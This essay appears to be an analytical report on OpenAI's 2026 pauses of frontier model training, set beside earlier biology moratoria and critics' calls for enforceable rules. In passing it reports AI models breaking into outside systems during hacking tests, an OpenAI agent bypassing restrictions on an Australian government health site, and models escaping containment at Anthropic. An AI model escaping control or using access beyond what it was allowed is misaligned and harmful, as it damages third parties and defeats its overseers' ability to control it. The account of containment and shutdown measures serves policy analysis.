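OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models and running them with tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and had done more tests in which people try to defeat them. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more work on alignment. Customers could still use ChatGPT as before.

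The pause lasted until 1 October, or about 11 days, according to OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November. By then a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the company was continually using its strongest models to test their own containment. It had also stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training, as Campbell (2026) had reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. These measures are a much better response to the September failure than a promise to be careful, but the main evidence for them is the company's own account.

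| What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, 1974 | 7 months | Agreement at Asilomar on precautions; NIH guidelines 16 months later |
| Experiments on the spread of H5N1, 2012 | 1 year; planned for 60 days | The researchers' own declaration, before American rules were ready |
| Work towards mirror bacteria, 2024 | Continuing | Nothing yet; strong evidence of safety would be needed |
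| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | OpenAI's decision |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, August 2026 | Until 28 August | OpenAI's decision |
| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI's decision, after it had set itself conditions |

### What OpenAI's warnings and pauses did for each other

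Axios thought the slowdown over Astra might be the first time a leading developer had publicly held back a model specifically because of its hacking skill. The delay was a costly signal that OpenAI could have avoided by keeping the test result to itself. The pauses after the break-ins are weaker signals because OpenAI had already embarrassed itself publicly by then. A company in that position may stop to protect its reputation, or because it has no safe way to carry on.

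The disclosures helped other companies discover incidents they had missed, which silent pauses couldn't have done. After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta discovered similar incidents of their own, Harrison Dupré recounts. Anthropic went through more than 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had got out, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. If OpenAI had fixed its own systems and kept quiet, those companies might never have found out.

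Politicians also responded to the incidents. TechSpot mentions a Senate investigation into the break-in, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. TechSpot reports that the Australian authorities heard about the incident only in September. By then OpenAI had stopped, fixed its systems and started again.

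It is harder to tell whether rivals gained. In August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* called this difference a public gap between the two companies. By late September, though, 北京商报 was reporting that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused some training it considered non-essential, so Anthropic does not appear to have been racing to exploit its rival's delay.

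OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation set it back against competitors, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The setback was probably modest. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first reporting concern about the model's hacking skill, and for a developer that produces a model every three months, the September pause took up about an eighth of the time between models. These cases therefore provide little evidence for or against the argument that rivals would gain ground during a pause of six months or a year.

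### Why stopping was easier for biologists

The biologists in 1974 were a fairly small group who knew one another and published in the same journals. A laboratory that ignored the halt would have had trouble publishing its results, and other biologists would have known. OpenAI's competitors don't have to publish how they train their models, so any of them could have kept going without outsiders noticing.

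Public funders also gave the biologists' agreement some force. An American university that broke the 1976 guidelines could lose its NIH grants, and in 2014 the White House could halt experiments by refusing to fund them. AI developers raise money from investors and customers, so no American agency can end a training run by withholding a grant. The insulin race suggests that private money can weaken such an agreement, since the NIH guidelines didn't bind the company that won.

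The biologists also had less money at stake. When Berg postponed his experiment, he risked losing credit for a discovery. OpenAI delayed a product that it expected to sell to millions of people, and many of the staff who would have to carry out a longer pause own shares in the company. These financial stakes could make OpenAI's short pauses a stronger signal of concern than the biologists' longer ones, but they also make a long pause much less likely.

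OpenAI had the easier task in one respect. Its managers could stop a training run the same day without persuading anybody else, while Berg's group had to convince laboratories all over the world. But because OpenAI acted alone, its halt covered only its own work. Under coordinated pausing, its August finding would have stopped related work elsewhere too.

Several critics think pauses like these don't address the main problem. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". When OpenAI called off the release of another model in late September, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from academics, who mostly welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than the company to make it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield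 complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see", and called for enforceable rules from governments. Fazl Barez of Oxford asked what developers should do during a pause.

The biology cases partly support the critics. The recombinant DNA halt worked best because its organisers had asked at the start for a meeting and official rules, so everybody knew what the halt was for. The flu researchers first set the length of their pause, then found that governments needed six times as long. OpenAI's conditions for ending its September pause resembled the recombinant DNA organisers' requests more than the flu researchers' time limit, but they applied to only one company, and no regulator or rival had agreed to them.

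OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers and government measures that change their incentives, and promises concrete proposals on pacing. According to ai-today.org, the plan published under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would set a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. But the plan doesn't specify the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

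AI companies that even discuss a joint slowdown face a legal risk that the scientists at Asilomar didn't. TechSpot reported that after Altman backed Amodei's call to slow development, their companies' public agreement helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.
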